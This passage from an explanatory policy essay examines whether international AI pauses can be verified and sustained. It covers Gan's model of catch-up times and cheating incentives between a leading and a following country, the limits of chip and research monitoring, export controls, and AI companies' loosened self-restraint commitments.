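Koopmanschap and Barten took the figure of 10,000 chips from a single study that used public images. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody outside them can say by how much. Koopmanschap and Barten also accept that a determined state might hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Barnett also points out that governments would need largely the same chip registers, inspectors and monitored buildings to slow AI down or steer it as they would to stop it. This bears directly on the claim that people can only continue or halt. A halt does have one advantage, because inspectors can check that a chip is off more easily than they can check what it is doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the MIRI draft, would require owners to switch off their chips where inspectors cannot tell whether the chips are doing forbidden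 work. But it would be odd if people could monitor a complete halt and had no way at all to monitor a cap.

### How long two rivals could keep a pause

Inspectors also have to find a violation while there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) works out how that time changes during a pause. The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, and uses the same 18-month stretch of development as Gan's earlier paper.

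The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has already discovered. It learns a lot from the leader while the gap is wide and less as the gap closes. A leader that stops therefore stays ahead for longer than six months. Let *u* be the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If research speeds stay constant,

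catch-up time = lead × (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

A six-month lead lasts about 12 months if copying supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress (*u* = 4), and six months if the follower copies nothing.

Gan writes that a leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Gan took this figure from the AI Futures Project rather than deriving it, and worked backwards to find that copying would have to account for about 81 per cent of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured the real share.

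A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely. In Gan's scenario, it needs to spend only about 0.85 per cent of its compute on making AI more capable, and it finishes in 47 months instead of 18. By the end, though, the follower has caught up and the leader has no time left to react to anything.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating late in the pause has more compute to cheat with than one that starts early.

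| Month of the pause in which the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to catch the leader |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

To find out when the pause stops being worth keeping, Gan gives each outcome a value. A country gets 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it starts developing again and both are back in the race. Let *p* be the chance of a timely discovery. Cheating doesn't pay if

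3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p* ≤ 2.5

which holds when *p* is at least 32 per cent. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors need to work harder to keep *p* that high. Each country will pay for inspections only up to what it gains from the pause, which is 1.5. In the main example the cost exceeds this once the follower can catch up in less than 6.9 months, and that happens 18.9 months into the pause.

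| Change to the example | Last month in which both would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | They never start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | They never start |

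These dates are not forecasts, because they depend on values that Gan chose for the outcomes, and Gan says that no evidence guides the main ones. With the AI Futures Project's much higher risks, both countries would keep the pause only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In the first months, a race would be so deadly that the leader would stay paused even if the follower cheated, and the follower would know this. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed were lower, at 25 per cent, a pause at the normal inspection cost would hold for only about three days. A 32 per cent chance of discovery would deter only a country that weighs the odds as Gan supposes, and a country that cheated anyway would escape discovery about two times in three.

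The benefits are just as uncertain. A two-year mutual pause cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent if the danger ends when the first country finishes developing its AI. If the second country carries on with its own afterwards, the chance is still 79 per cent.

The shrinking of the catch-up time is a more reliable result than any of the dates, since it follows from growth in compute. Gan assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, which looks reasonable, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in November 2026 that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But if governments also stopped the stock of chips from growing, a late cheat in Gan's model would have no more compute than an early one, and the catch-up time would stay the same. Two of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap chip production.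 Negotiators who want a pause of several years, such as the five-year one in the AI Futures Project's own plan, have good reason to include such a cap.

### What inspectors cannot yet see

Ansari's survey of hardware covers 20 ways to monitor or control chips, and the ones a treaty would need most are the least ready. Software can already recognise AI training from a data centre's electricity and network use with 95 per cent accuracy when the owner cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work. H100 chips count their own operations, but the counters are designed for finding faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. Leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure counter, and another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use.

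Together that is five and a half to eight years, longer than the three-year pause in Gan's main example. A treaty signed soon would therefore depend on on-site inspectors, cameras and, where those were not enough, switching off chips. Monitoring what people do with finished models is no easier. Ansari's later paper found commercial technology for 15 of 20 possible methods, but none was adequate against a capable state trying to cheat.

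Research is even harder to monitor. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that developers used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide to work out about half of the innovations in two well-known models. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. The paper lists 28 measures that might still help, including rewards for whistleblowers, surprise inspections and AI programs that check a company's code for forbidden work.

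The task is less hopeless for two reasons. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need to test them at a site large enough for others to detect. And probably only some tens of thousands of people are able to advance the most capable AI. Scher guesses that if governments made such research a crime, the effort going into it would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, then even at 10 per cent, a tenfold gain that had taken one year would take ten, and gains made under a fixed cap would total about twofold after three years instead of a thousandfold.

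Scher calls the guess speculative, and it assumes that people do the research. AI systems that can do the research are easy to copy and need no salary or visa, so governments that want to restrict it have a much better chance before such systems spread. Companies are already using AI for a growing share of the work.

### What governments and companies have done so far

The United States has tried to control the pace of AI in China. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres abroad. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely lost access to that computing power. A company's prediction about a rule it dislikes is weaker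 evidence than a measured delay, but it still suggests that a government can affect the speed of AI.

However, export controls slow a rival without limiting the country that imposes them. They may also delay the rival less than better security would. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the time it needs to catch a paused leader, while halving the rate at which it copies the leader adds 2.9 months.

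AI companies have mostly loosened their promises to limit themselves. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker commitment to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI can relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Both changes make a company's caution depend on what its rivals do, which is how Kaczynski expected competitors to behave.

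*Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), a September AFP report carried by Geo News, found that none of the leading companies was willing to slow down alone. The only concrete step Anthropic and OpenAI had taken by then was to let in outside observers. Anthropic has since held back a training run for six weeks and adopted its 14-day wait, which is more than the report gave reason to expect but not enough to lose much of any lead it has.

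In December 2026, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their research on cryptography after their models found weaknesses in codes. On 5 December the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. Restricting access limits who can use the findings, but it doesn't stop another laboratory from discovering the same weaknesses.
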